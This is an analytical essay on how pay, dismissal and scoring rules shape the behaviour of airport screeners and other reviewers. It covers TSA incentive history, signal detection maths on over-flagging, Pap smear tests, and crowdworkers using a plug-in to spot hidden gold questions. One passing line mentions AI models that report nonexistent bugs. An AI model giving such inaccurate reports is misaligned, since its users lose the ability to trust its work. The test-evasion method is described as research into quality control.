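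*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizers* (Labor Notes, 2013) reports that a union contract signed in 2012 then unlinked tests from bonuses. Under the Transportation Officer Performance System, which followed PASS, the annual proficiency review was "not a part of the pay-for-performance program", according to a contract text published by AFGE (2017). Failing could still end an officer's career, but a high score no longer earned a bonus. This separation makes sense for a test with a fixed pass mark, because a screener well above the mark gains nothing by chasing the last few points, which are the most likely to come from familiarity with the test.

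From the 2020 fiscal year, the ratings went back to two levels. Officers either met standards or didn't, and those who did were eligible for a raise or award if funds allowed. A new Model Officer programme gave additional money or recognition to the best performers during the year. The TSA said the change would cut burdensome reporting. It also reduced the importance of small differences between officers, which ratings measure badly. The drawback is that the largest rewards depend on someone choosing a model officer, and PASS had drawn complaints of favouritism for the same reason.

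The union's AFGE Council 100 described a later change in which service pay would replace the performance system's salary increases, while one-off cash awards and the Model Officer programme stayed. Policy has since moved back towards rewarding performance. When the government moved to end collective bargaining for screeners in March 2025, TSA (2025) promised opportunities based on performance, "not longevity or union membership". AVweb's *Officials Look to Void Labor Contract for 47,000 TSA Officers* reported that a new labour framework was to take effect on January 11, 2026, and that the union said it would fight the decision in court.

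The statute requires annual evaluations of every screener and retraining for those who fail covert tests, so these duties don't depend on the contract. The end of the contract also doesn't necessarily link pay to the tests again. During the earlier negotiations, the TSA itself insisted on keeping the proficiency review out of the pay scheme and called this non-negotiable.

### Certification and dismissal

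Under the statute, screeners may stay in the job only if an annual evaluation shows that they still meet the standards, have a satisfactory record and have the necessary knowledge and skills. The TSA does this through the Annual Proficiency Review. Officers look for prohibited items in X-ray images on a computer away from the checkpoint, and an assessor watches them perform practical tasks such as pat-downs and bag searches. Which parts they take depends on whether they screen passengers, checked baggage or both. An officer who fails a part gets remedial training and another attempt. After two failures, or in some cases three, the agency can remove the officer from the job.

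Dismissal can improve detection even if nobody works harder, because it removes the weakest reviewers. The gain is often modest. Suppose that 90 of an airport's 100 screeners catch 85% of threats and the other ten catch 60%. If they all see similar bags, the airport catches 82.5% of threats. If it identifies the ten without error and replaces them with recruits who catch 75%, the figure rises to 84%. If the test is noisy, the airport will also dismiss some of the 85% group and lose part of the gain. Having enough planted items for a fair decision therefore matters more for dismissal than for retraining.

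The threat of dismissal might also make everyone else more careful, or it might make them anxious. Lowell Denny, a serving officer who wrote the *Labor Notes* article, described months of worry during each round of tests: "You don't know who's going to be walked out next." TSA officials told GAO that unnecessary anxiety had affected officers' performance. In 2015 the agency spread the review over the year, moved the practical tests to realistic settings such as unused lanes, and allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt. Pass rates rose after the changes, but practice runs would raise them whether or not anxiety was the problem.

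Screeners and their unions objected to people losing their jobs over these particular tests, not to testing itself. Denny objected most to the practical test. If an officer claimed to have completed a procedure and the assessor disagreed, the assessor's view prevailed, and managers had resisted calls to film the tests. He also criticised a multiple-choice quiz on procedures because some questions were ambiguous and officers lost marks for answers that matched their own airport's instructions. He found the X-ray test less controversial, but complained that the practice software was far easier than the test.

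Pass rates seem to have depended on who was marking. In 2009 AFGE claimed that more than half of officers nationwide and up to 80% at some airports had failed the practical test at the first attempt. It blamed newly appointed assessors and the loss of the usual refresher training. The union had an interest in making the test look bad, but TSA officials also told GAO that first-attempt passes fell in 2010 because the agency's own staff had taken over the marking from a contractor and scored less flexibly. Screeners are unlikely to have become much worse at pat-downs over the same period.

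The image test had a different problem. In March 2008 Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, admitted in an email to officers that they were "trained and tested on different standards", which did not reflect how they did their jobs. The agency paused and revised the test and gave officers three chances to pass. But failures on the old version still counted, so an officer who had already failed twice had only one attempt at the new one, as a union lawyer pointed out in Government Executive's *Union calls for investigation into TSA turnover* (2008). It is hard to see how the agency could justify this after conceding that the old test was flawed. The lawyer also objected that officers could fail for flagging too many images. That complaint has much less merit, because without such a rule a screener could pass by flagging everything.

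Managers can misapply a sound test. According to AFGE, screeners at Orlando who did no passenger screening had to take the passenger parts of the recertification test, against TSA policy, and those who failed lost their jobs.

The agency mainly replied that the law obliged it to test, but this is only a partial answer. The statute requires an annual, documented evaluation and bars anyone who falls short from screening, but the passage reproduced in the PASS directive does not prescribe pass-fail examinations. Denny suggested monitoring officers as they worked, which might also satisfy the statute. However, informal monitoring would give even more discretion to supervisors, whom the unions already considered unfair. Rossides gave a better reply when she told the Senate that officers wanted to know their colleagues were equally competent. The TSA made a similar argument in 2025, citing a staff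 survey in which over 60% said poor performers were allowed to stay. Reviewers who do the job well also have an interest in a test that can remove poor performers.

### Do stakes improve detection?

In October 2007 *USA Today* disclosed a classified report on tests at three airports in 2006, in which TSA agents posing as passengers tried to take fake bombs through checkpoints. Private contractors screened passengers at San Francisco, and the TSA's own officers did so at the other two.

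| Airport | Screeners | Approximate number of tests | Fake bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Private | 145 | 80% |
| Chicago O'Hare | TSA | 75 | 40% |
| Los Angeles | TSA | 70 | 25% |

With this many tests, chance alone would move San Francisco's figure by about 7 points either way and the others by about 10 or 11. Luck therefore can't explain the gap, but its actual cause is much less certain.

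San Francisco's screeners faced covert tests several times a day. Frequent tests make targets less rare, which would improve detection even if the results had no consequences. The screeners might also have become familiar with the testers' devices, and so done better against fake bombs than they would against a real bomb of a different design.

The contractor also offered bonuses, which may have made screeners more careful. But PASS began in April 2006, so for much of that year the raises, bonuses and jobs of officers in Chicago and Los Angeles also depended on test results. The comparison is therefore between airports with different kinds of incentive and very different amounts of testing. If anything, it counts against the idea that tying money to an annual rating is enough.

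Private management might also explain the 2006 gap, since a contractor may find it easier to dismiss weak screeners or change how they work. GAO examined 3,238 covert tests from September 2002 to September 2004 and found that failure rates were "somewhat lower" at airports with private screeners. It warned against concluding that private screeners were better, because the TSA had not chosen the tests as a representative sample. Such a modest difference across many airports makes it unlikely that private management alone produced the much larger gap in 2006. The airports may have differed in checkpoint layout, queue length and staff experience too. San Francisco's results call for some caution because managers there tipped off screeners about covert tests in 2003 and 2004, though that doesn't show that they did so again.

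The three figures also count only hits. If San Francisco's screeners searched far more bags than the others, some of their advantage came from a lower threshold for searching a bag, not from better recognition. The extra searches might be worthwhile, but a manager who wants to copy the scheme would need to know how many there were.

The other airport evidence is also inconclusive. The federal assessment found that the share of TSA screeners above the national TIP standard had risen significantly since 2005, a period that includes the start of PASS. But the percentages are secret, and screeners were also gaining experience and getting new training. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some European airports reward or penalise screeners by TIP score. A higher score could mean better detection or better recognition of projected images.

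An airport authority could test this with an experiment. It could keep the number of covert tests the same for everyone, offer a bonus to randomly chosen teams, and use testers and devices that the screeners haven't seen before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of test items caught from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 tests in each group, or somewhat more because teammates tend to perform alike. The TSA was running roughly 6,500 covert tests a year when GAO reported in 2016, so the experiment would have used about a tenth of them.

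## Scoring false alarms so that over-flagging does not pay

San Francisco's screeners may have found more fake bombs in 2006 partly because they opened more bags. A scheme that rewards only catches gives every reviewer a similar reason to flag more. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how many more bags a screener should open to maximize the reward.

### When it pays to flag

Suppose a bag makes a screener slightly suspicious. If the bag contains a planted item, flagging it earns the reward for a hit and avoids the penalty for a miss. If the bag is clean, flagging it forfeits any reward for a correct pass and incurs the cost of a false alarm. Where p is the share of items with something planted in them, the screener does best to flag when

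likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (gain from a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(gain from a hit + cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a bag with a planted item is to give this impression than a clean bag. The right-hand side is called β. Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan (2008) used it to design payoffs for a luggage-search experiment in *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best criterion, c, as the natural logarithm of β divided by d′.

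The table applies the rule to a screener with a d′ of 2.5 when 3% of bags contain a planted item. The stake on an item is how much better off the screener is for getting it right than for getting it wrong.

| Stake on a planted item | Best criterion (c) | Planted items caught | Clean bags flagged | Needless searches per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on a clean bag | 1.39 | 44% | 0.4% | 4 |
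| 30 times as large | 0.03 | 89% | 10% | 97 |
| 300 times as large | −0.89 | 98% | 36% | 349 |
| Nothing at stake on clean bags | No limit | 100% | 100% | 970 |

The screener's skill is the same in every row. For every 1,000 bags, raising the stake from 30 to 300 times adds about three catches of planted items and about 250 needless searches, or 88 searches for each extra catch. The last row shows a score that counts only catches, so the best strategy is to flag everything. Few screeners would go that far, because flagging a bag holds up the lane and annoys colleagues, but nothing in the score discourages them from doing so.

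Rahman avoids the problem by paying Robinson $50 for correctly reporting a violation and $1.02 for a correct all-clear. The first payment is 49 times the second, which exactly offsets the rarity of violations and makes β equal to 1. A reviewer paid this way should flag whenever the evidence points even slightly towards a planted item.

An organisation can also shift the criterion by changing the share of planted items, without changing the rewards. Doubling that share from 3% to 6% roughly halves β, as doubling the stake on planted items would. A manager who increases both at once may see far more flags than expected.

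### What the extra searches achieve

If real bombs look the same to screeners as planted ones, the screener who moves from the second row to the third also catches 98% of real bombs instead of 89%. Whether this is worth the extra searches depends on how common real bombs are. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, the airport would find one more bomb for every 2.7 million extra searches. At two minutes a search and $30 an hour, that is about $2.7 million of staff time, which most governments would pay. If one bag in a billion contained a bomb, finding one more would cost $2.7 billion, not counting the passengers' time.

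The right stake therefore depends on how often real threats occur and how much harm a missed one causes. How often items are planted matters only because it affects how screeners respond to the stake.

This calculation also assumes that someone searches each flagged bag properly. Suppose hand searches find 95% of the bombs in flagged bags when screeners flag 10% of clean bags, so that the checkpoint stops 84% of bombs overall. If screeners flag 36% of clean bags, the same staff have to do more than three times as many searches and will probably do each one more quickly. If they then find fewer than 86% of the bombs in flagged bags, the checkpoint stops fewer bombs than before, even though screeners flag more of them.

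The TIP catch rate would not reflect this, because nobody has to find a projected pistol by hand, and it would rise to 98% while the checkpoint got worse.

People who handle flags may also stop taking them seriously. With one bomb per million bags, about one search in 113,000 would find a bomb under the lower stake, and about one in 366,000 under the higher one. Searchers are as likely as anyone else to miss things they almost never find. Programmers have a similar problem with AI models that report nonexistent bugs.

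### How people respond to payoffs

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, tested whether rewards could make up for the rarity of a target. They asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and the rewards and penalties for their answers. People detected a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. A model in which participants maximised their expected reward accurately predicted their detection rate under each combination of target frequency and reward. Participants also learned the best strategy quickly. The researchers suggested that similar rewards might help people find cancers in medical images.

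*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes one set of payoffs, called "Airport", in which participants lost more for a miss than for a false alarm and gained more for a hit than for a correct rejection. The formula predicts that these payoffs will increase flagging.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Reward delays quitting in visual search*, give two reasons for caution about the study by Navalpakkam and colleagues. First, each display appeared for only 50 milliseconds, so participants could become more willing to answer yes but could not look for longer, as they could in most real searches. Second, the payoffs had no stable effect in the first experiment, but they worked in a second, where participants competed for the highest payout. Small payments alone may have little effect, and ranking screeners could have a much larger one.

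In Kang and colleagues' first experiment, participants looked for a vertical bar in displays of six bars, each shown for up to three seconds. Half the displays contained the target, and the colour of each display signalled whether a quick, correct answer would earn points. Among the 65 people analysed, the chance of a reward cut misses from 18.1% to 12.5% and raised false alarms from 2.9% to 4.8%. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change, but their criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.30.

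Participants in this experiment could earn the same reward for correctly reporting that the target was absent as for correctly reporting that it was present, but they still became more willing to say it was present. They also searched slightly longer before giving up when it was absent. With equal rewards and targets in half the displays, the best criterion is zero, so the reward reduced people's excessive reluctance to report a target and did not make them over-flag. In a second experiment with 33 people, misses fell from 13.1% to 9.4% with no reliable rise in false alarms, and d′ increased slightly. A reward can therefore improve the search itself as well as the criterion.

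Two experiments with simulated luggage used much more lopsided payoffs. Lacson and colleagues asked 90 people to search images for weapons among travel items, or for fruit among vegetables. Targets appeared in 20% of images. One group gained 350 points for a hit and lost 50 for a miss, while another gained 50 for a hit and lost 350 for a miss. Both groups lost 24 points for a false alarm and gained one for correctly passing an image with no target. A third group gained one point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Points determined a bonus of up to $7.

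The formula gives the same β of 0.25 for the group rewarded mainly for hits and the group penalised mainly for misses, so both should have flagged an image even when the evidence favoured a harmless one by almost four to one. Both were far more cautious. During training, the group rewarded mainly for hits waited until the evidence favoured a target by about 4.7 to one, which was not reliably different from the 5.5 to one for the group with equal points. The group penalised mainly for misses needed only about 2.8 to one. The next day, when the researchers hid the payoffs and introduced new targets, that group was still the readiest to flag.

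That group also had a lower d′ in training, 1.94 compared with 2.35 for the group with equal points. Some of this difference may come from the measure itself, because in the study by Sterchi and colleagues, the professional screeners' d′ dropped when they merely became more willing to flag.

*The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning* (Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues, 2009) used the same point values. The table shows how participants did on the second day, when they searched for weapons they had not seen before.

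| Points during training | Weapons caught | Clean bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly gained for hits | 61% | 60% |
| Mainly lost for misses | 56% | 27% |
| Equal for all answers | 51% | 20% |
| None | 48% | 23% |

People rewarded mainly for hits flagged clean bags almost as often as bags with weapons, so their flags were almost useless for telling the two apart. Their false alarm rate was significantly higher than any other group's. The evidence that they caught more weapons is weaker, because all the significant differences in catches that Brennan and colleagues report involve a fifth group. That group trained without points and without seeing the targets beforehand, and it did best, catching 66% of weapons with a 12% false alarm rate.

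The two experiments had conflicting results on whether rewards for hits or penalties for misses lead to more flagging. The groups were small, and the statistics from Brennan and colleagues cover only about 78 people in five groups, so chance may explain some of the difference. A manager shouldn't assume that calling the same payoff a bonus or a penalty will prevent over-flagging.

There is stronger evidence that people shift their criteria less than the formula recommends. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) tested five ways of shifting criteria, two of which used rewards, with about 200 people in each condition. People moved their criteria in every condition, but always stopped short of the point that would have earned the most. The 36% in the earlier table is therefore probably too high for human reviewers under those stakes, at least at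 first. Reviewers whose jobs depend on the score, and who have years to learn how to raise it, may get closer to 36%.

A reward aimed at rare targets may cause fewer false alarms than a general reward for hits. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had online participants search for any of three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets shown. Participants missed rare targets more often and found them more slowly, but this effect was smaller when they earned seven points for the rarest target and fewer for the others than when they earned two points for each. Rarity still mattered more than the reward, however, and the study compared separate groups of only about 36 people. Other experiments they cite found that rewards did not overcome the effect of rarity.

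### Pap smears and suspicious emails

In the United States, people who read Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, have to pass a proficiency test every year. The federal rules give a pathologist two hours to classify ten slides, at least one of them from each of four categories. These are the points for each answer:

| Correct answer | Answered "unsatisfactory" | Answered "benign" | Answered "low-grade" | Answered "high-grade or cancer" |
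|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-grade abnormality | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| High-grade abnormality or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

The heaviest penalty is for calling a high-grade slide benign, which scores 15 points less than the right answer. Calling a benign slide high-grade scores 10 points less. To get the most points on average, a pathologist who is unsure between the two should answer "high-grade" if its probability is above 40%.

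The pass mark of 90 makes the incentive much stronger. If a pathologist has classified the other nine slides correctly, wrongly calling the tenth high-grade leaves 90 points, which is a pass, but wrongly calling it benign leaves 85, which is a fail. A pathologist with even slight doubt is therefore safer answering "high-grade". Cytotechnologists, who usually read the slides first, get five points for calling a benign slide abnormal, so they can do this twice and still pass.

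A light penalty for false alarms is defensible in a test meant to catch people who miss cancers, but a patient whose benign smear is called high-grade may have an unnecessary biopsy. Examinees know they are being tested, so they can overcall for two hours and return to their usual threshold at work. The main harm may be that the test becomes worse at distinguishing skilled readers from cautious ones.

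Simulated phishing creates a similar incentive. Employers send staff imitations of the fraudulent emails that criminals use to steal passwords, and some retrain or discipline people who click on the links. If employees can be warned for clicking but face no penalty for reporting a genuine email, they have reason to report anything slightly odd. The security team then has to read the reports, and a customer's invoice may go unanswered in the meantime.

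An employer can count the genuine emails that employees report, since the security team checks each report. It is harder to count the genuine emails that nervous employees delete or ignore. To estimate that number, the employer could send some harmless but unfamiliar messages that need a reply and see how many people answer.

### Did tougher tests cause the queues of 2016?

After its screeners failed covert tests in 2015, the TSA retrained them and revised its procedures. GAO told the Senate in June 2016 that the agency had also developed new performance measures that put more emphasis on security effectiveness. By then, long queues had formed at American airports. A plausible explanation is that screeners who had been criticised for misses were now searching too many bags.

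John Roth, the inspector general whose office had run the tests, gave a different explanation at the same hearing. In Roth (2016), *Frustrated Travelers*, he called the queues "not mysterious" because the TSA had fewer screeners and more passengers than ever before. The agency had expected to need fewer staff because of expedited screening, in which passengers it considers low-risk keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. It asked to cut 1,441 full-time screeners in its 2015 budget and 1,666 in the next.

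Tougher security did contribute, but mainly by limiting expedited screening rather than by changing how individual screeners judged bags. Earlier audits had found that the TSA was expediting people whose risk it had not properly assessed. The agency tightened its rules, and the number of people receiving expedited screening fell by 20%. If 40% of passengers had been getting it before, for example, the standard lanes would have had to handle 13% more people. Roth thought the staffing plan was far too optimistic even without that change.

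Extra bag searches could still have lengthened the queues. In the simplest textbook model, with one server and random arrivals, if a lane is busy 90% of the time, spending 5% longer on each passenger doubles the average wait. To show that over-flagging contributed, the TSA would have to compare the share of bags searched before and after the tests, separately for standard and expedited lanes. Staffing and passenger numbers are the better-supported explanation, so the queues are weak evidence that tougher tests lead to over-flagging.

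### Charging for false alarms

The most direct remedy is to fine reviewers for false alarms. A scheme that pays 60 cents for each planted item caught could deduct two cents for each false alarm, which makes the stake on a planted item 30 times the stake on a clean one. Paying two cents for each correct pass would have the same effect on β, but would cost the organisation far more because nearly every bag is clean. Since people respond less to payoffs than the formula predicts, the organisation should adjust the fine after seeing how many bags reviewers flag.

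A flag can be reasonable even if the search finds nothing. A screener who can't see what is behind a laptop should have the bag opened. Penalizing screeners when such a search finds nothing would teach them to pass bags they can't judge. The penalty should therefore apply only to flags that a trained reader, who sees the image but not the search result, considers unreasonable.

Telling reviewers about their false alarms may not be enough to reduce them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which students looked for cancers in mammograms. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than students who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms, and their d′ did not change. The researchers next told people that both their misses and their false alarms were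 worse than average. False alarms still increased, and the reduction in misses was no longer reliable. These scores had no consequences for the participants, however, so an actual penalty for false alarms might work better.

In another experiment in the same paper, students who read a passage about the lives that screening saves missed fewer cancers than students who read a neutral passage, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Reminding reviewers why the work matters takes little effort, though experienced radiologists presumably know this already.

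### Finding out which flags are false

Ordinary TIP logs can't be used to penalize false alarms, because an alarm on a bag with no planted image may be a needless flag or a real find. A screener on a route where many passengers forget to remove water bottles would look like an over-flagger for correctly flagging them.

For checked baggage, Buser and colleagues describe stored images of harmless bags, and the airport can base the charge on how often screeners flag them. With 200 of these clean images, it could measure a 10% false alarm rate to within about four percentage points. The clean images have to be as hard to recognise as the planted threats, or screeners will learn to pass them on sight. They should also include some bags that are hard to screen, because using only neatly packed suitcases would understate everyone's false alarm rate.

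This doesn't work at a cabin checkpoint, where the screener can see the bags and their owners. Instead, the person who opens a flagged bag could record what they found and link it to the screener's decision. The airport would know how many searches found nothing and could compare screeners who work in the same lanes at similar times. Searchers are often the screener's colleagues, though, so a supervisor would need to check a sample of the records.

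### Capping flags or scoring sensitivity

A cap on flags is easier to run because it doesn't require anyone to decide which flags were false. Limiting a screener to flagging 10% of bags also gives them a reason to flag the most suspicious ones. In theory, for any permitted false alarm rate, flagging the items with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most threats.

But a screener who has used up the day's allowance by noon must either break the rule or pass the next suspicious bag. Bags also differ between routes and seasons. An organisation could instead set an expected range for each lane and review the work of anyone who stays outside it for a month. That would discourage over-flagging without making the screener hesitate over any one bag.

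Using d′, the usual measure of sensitivity, to score screeners can reward them for flagging less, even though scoring sensitivity seems the neatest way to reward telling good items from bad rather than flagging itself. This happens with the unequal spread that Sterchi and colleagues found in their second experiment. For example, someone who catches 80% of threats with 5% false alarms has a d′ of 2.5. If the same person became stricter about what to flag, they could have a d′ of 2.8 with 1% false alarms, but they would catch only 69% of threats.

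The alternative measure, d_a, removes this incentive if the organisation has estimated the spread correctly from its own reviewers and images. It still requires a proper false alarm rate, which cabin TIP doesn't supply. It also doesn't measure the criterion, so two screeners can have the same d_a even if one searches three times as many bags as the other. An organisation that rewards d_a therefore has to set a separate target for how often reviewers flag clean items, based on how many searches its staff can do properly.

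## Keeping planted items from being recognised

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) draws on fieldnotes, interviews and video recordings collected at an Italian international airport from April 2013 to March 2015. Bassetti reported that screeners there recognised some TIP images because they looked artificial. A screener who can do this gets many hits and few false alarms, so even a scheme that penalises needless flags would reward them.

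The guards also discussed projected images as they appeared and swapped stories about earlier ones, so the whole group learned the system's patterns. Managers sometimes sent a guard a formal letter about a poor TIP score. Guards showed these letters to their colleagues without embarrassment, because none of them accepted how the airport calculated the scores.

### What gives a planted image away

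To measure how common the problem is, Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners, five of whom said the software sometimes put threats in impossible or odd positions. In a placement artifact, the threat appears to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, it lies at an angle that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees among neatly packed clothes. Only a few screeners mentioned wrong colours, sizes or edges, and none had noticed a sound or delay that gave the projection away. Four complained about images that had no technical flaw but showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

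The researchers then asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of its TIP images, with at least 12 screeners rating each one. The screeners saw placement artifacts in 17% of the images and alignment artifacts in 15%, with at least one of these artifacts in 24%. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. In all, they found an artifact, an unrealistic scenario or both in 34% of the images.

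Most of the problems were in images of trays holding loose items such as shoes, keys and jackets. These images made up about half the total, and screeners found a problem in 65% of them, compared with 8% of the images that showed a threat inside a bag or suitcase. A flat X-ray image of a full bag doesn't show which object lies on top of another, so almost any position for the threat looks possible.

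Screeners at work may notice fewer flaws than this. The raters had just spent an hour learning about each kind of artifact, and when asked whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14% of images. But people can also respond to flaws they aren't aware of. Most screeners have never seen an X-ray of a real bomb, so they may not know that a projected one has the wrong colour.

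### How much the flaws raise the catch rate

In December 2025 Riz à Porta and colleagues published a test of whether these flaws make threats easier to find. They showed the 600 images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the rating study. Each screener judged 150 images with a projected threat and 450 without, and had to click on anything suspicious. A quarter of the threat images were ones that screeners had missed at the airport. The miss rate there was only about 12%, so the study included extra missed images to have enough to analyse.

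The researchers analysed the results with a path model, a set of linked equations that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, clutter might raise the miss rate only indirectly, by putting more objects in front of the threat. The table shows how many standard deviations the miss rate changes when each feature increases by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same.

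| Feature of the image | Direct effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Threat shown from a difficult angle | +0.50 |
| Other items overlap the threat | +0.30 |
| Threat poorly aligned with its surroundings | −0.16 |
| Threat seems to pass through another object | −0.03 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Complex bag | −0.02 (not reliably different from zero) |

Complex bags did make threats harder to find, but through overlap, with an indirect effect of +0.24.

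Screeners missed misaligned threats less often than aligned ones, by an estimated 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Placement artifacts, such as a bomb passing through a heel, made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts the eye before a screener has identified the object, whereas a screener has to see the bomb before noticing that it is placed impossibly.

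They conclude that screeners mainly search for threats and not for artifacts. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats, but only one in six were misaligned, so they must have found most of them in some other way. This is a good argument that screeners don't hunt only for artifacts, since anyone who did would soon fail the test. Screeners also couldn't gain much by getting better at spotting artifacts. On these figures, they already catch about 94% of misaligned threats, and catching the rest would add only about one point to the overall catch rate.

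These results are weaker evidence about what happens under pressure, because the researchers did not vary the stakes. We can't tell from them whether a bonus or the threat of dismissal would make screeners look harder for artifacts. A few screeners could also depend heavily on artifacts even if the average screener does not.

The researchers acknowledge that their data are correlational. They used flaws that the software happened to produce, so the 6.5-point estimate depends on the assumptions in the path model. They also used flat, single-view images, and newer machines that produce rotatable 3D images may create different artifacts. An experiment could settle most of these questions by showing the same threat in the same bag, sometimes aligned and sometimes not, to screeners with and without a bonus.

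Easy bags distort the score much more than artifacts do. When the researchers left out images of simple bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 points. The threat in a simple bag is in plain view, so screeners can find it without recognising the test. But a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener who detects 88% of planted threats might find fewer than 80% of well-hidden ones. All screeners get some easy bags, so comparisons between them may still be fair. The problem is greater for an airport that uses the score to estimate how many real bombs its screeners would find.

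### Learning the library by heart

A realistic planted image can still be familiar to screeners. At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, each of the two image libraries contained only about 250 different objects. If the software chose images at random, the average screener would see about three-quarters of the objects in each library within a year and about 94% within two years.

The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. At that minimum rate, an object would stay in the library for about ten years, and the average screener would see it about 14 times.

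Some of this familiarity is useful. Screeners who have seen many pistols from different angles will probably recognise the next one, because pistols look much alike. Homemade bombs vary more. About 600 of the 1,000 images in each library showed them, covering around 150 different devices. A screener who has learned those 150 could score very well and still fail to recognise a bomb built differently. Catch rates at this airport rose over the four years, and growing familiarity with the library is one possible reason.

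Screeners who talk to each other, as those at the Italian airport did, can learn to recognise a library of planted items faster than any of them could alone. Describing an unusual device is enough to warn a colleague who hasn't seen it yet. Rewards and punishments give people more reason to share such descriptions, unless the airport ranks its screeners against each other.

### After the reveal

After the system removes a projected pistol, screeners may be tempted to skip the second look at the bag, because the only suspicious thing in it was fake and passengers are waiting. No published study seems to have measured how often they skip it.

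The direct risk is limited because a smuggler can't tell which bags will get a planted threat. Even if screeners waved through every bag after its planted threat was revealed, an airport that plants threats in 2.9% of bags would miss less than 3% of the real threats it would otherwise have caught.

It would be worse if screeners came to assume that every gun on the monitor was a test. TSA's *This Isn't a Threat Image Projection (TIP); Stay Vigilant* (2023) is about a real rifle that an officer found in a bag in New Orleans, and its headline suggests that the agency is aware of this danger. But the TIP procedure gives some protection, because a screener who mistakes a real rifle for a projection still has to press the button to get credit for it, and staff then search the bag. Rewarding hits helps here by giving screeners a reason to press the button whether or not they think the gun is real.

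That protection disappears once a screener has caught a planted threat in a bag and expects no second test in it. An airport could log how long screeners spend checking the bag again, and could occasionally plant another threat in it. If screeners caught the second threat much less often than the first, the airport would know that they were assuming a bag was safe once the first threat was revealed as planted.

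### How online workers can find the test questions

Companies that pay online workers to label images or text often hide questions with known answers, called gold questions, among the ordinary ones. A worker who gets too many of them wrong may lose pay or access to the job. On the platform Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower, workers by default began with a quiz of ten gold questions. They then saw pages of ten questions, one of them gold, and had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

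Gold questions are expensive because experts usually have to supply the answers and the company pays workers for labels it already has. Companies therefore keep the set small and show each gold question to many workers. The platform never shows a worker the same one twice, so workers can only tell which questions keep coming back if they work together.

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes a browser plug-in that would let workers exploit this. The plug-in removes the worker's identity from the page and turns each question into a short code, so that similar questions get similar codes. It sends the codes to a shared server, which counts how often each question has appeared. Once the counts fall into two clear groups, the plug-in marks the more frequent questions as probably gold. This shows workers where to take care but doesn't supply any answers.

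Suppose a job has 2,000 ordinary questions, each given to three workers, and 100 gold questions. After 50 workers have done the quiz and one further page, the average gold question has appeared five or six times and the average ordinary question less than once. In the researchers' model, the chance of recognising a gold question passes 99.9% after 50 workers, even if each has done only ten tasks. A larger gold set slows recognition. When gold questions make up more than 16% of the questions and the average worker answers 30, the chance is still below 20% after a quarter of the work.

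In a longer study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. Their simulated workers carefully answered any question the tool rated at least 50% likely to be gold and spent no time on the rest. In the first job, once the tool had enough data, workers could finish a page in about a fifth of the usual time, except in a version with unusually many gold questions and ten workers for each ordinary question. In the second job, which had 13,371 questions, they saved about half their time. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark in both jobs.

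These simulations assume that every worker uses the tool. If only one worker in ten did, it would learn too slowly to save much time. The simulations also assume that people would use it to avoid work, so the researchers ran an experiment to see what real workers would do.

In one experiment, 244 people were recruited to read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and say whether each review mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of which was a planted "gold" question. One group had no tool for spotting gold questions, another had a tool that marked all of them, and the last group had a tool that missed a third of them and marked another third with low confidence.

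Workers with the perfect tool spent more time on the marked questions and less on the others than workers without the tool, but about the same time overall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the tool. They also did better on the ordinary questions. After the first three pages, by which point workers had had time to see that the tool worked, those with it answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly, while those without it answered 64% correctly. Workers with the unreliable tool behaved much like those who had none.

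The researchers suggest that workers felt less stress when they knew where the test was. That may be true, but the gain on ordinary questions was statistically reliable only after the researchers left out the first three pages. The workers also knew that the tool came from the people who had set the task and could see their answers. People using their own tool, with another paid job waiting, might behave more like the simulated workers. Workers in the experiment did not always want to ignore much of the job, even though the simulations show that they could have done so and kept their gold scores.

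A single worker who runs several fake accounts can also do the pooling. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a method of catching such workers that groups accounts with similar answers and then checks the groups with gold questions. According to the survey, these workers may identify the gold questions and disguise themselves.

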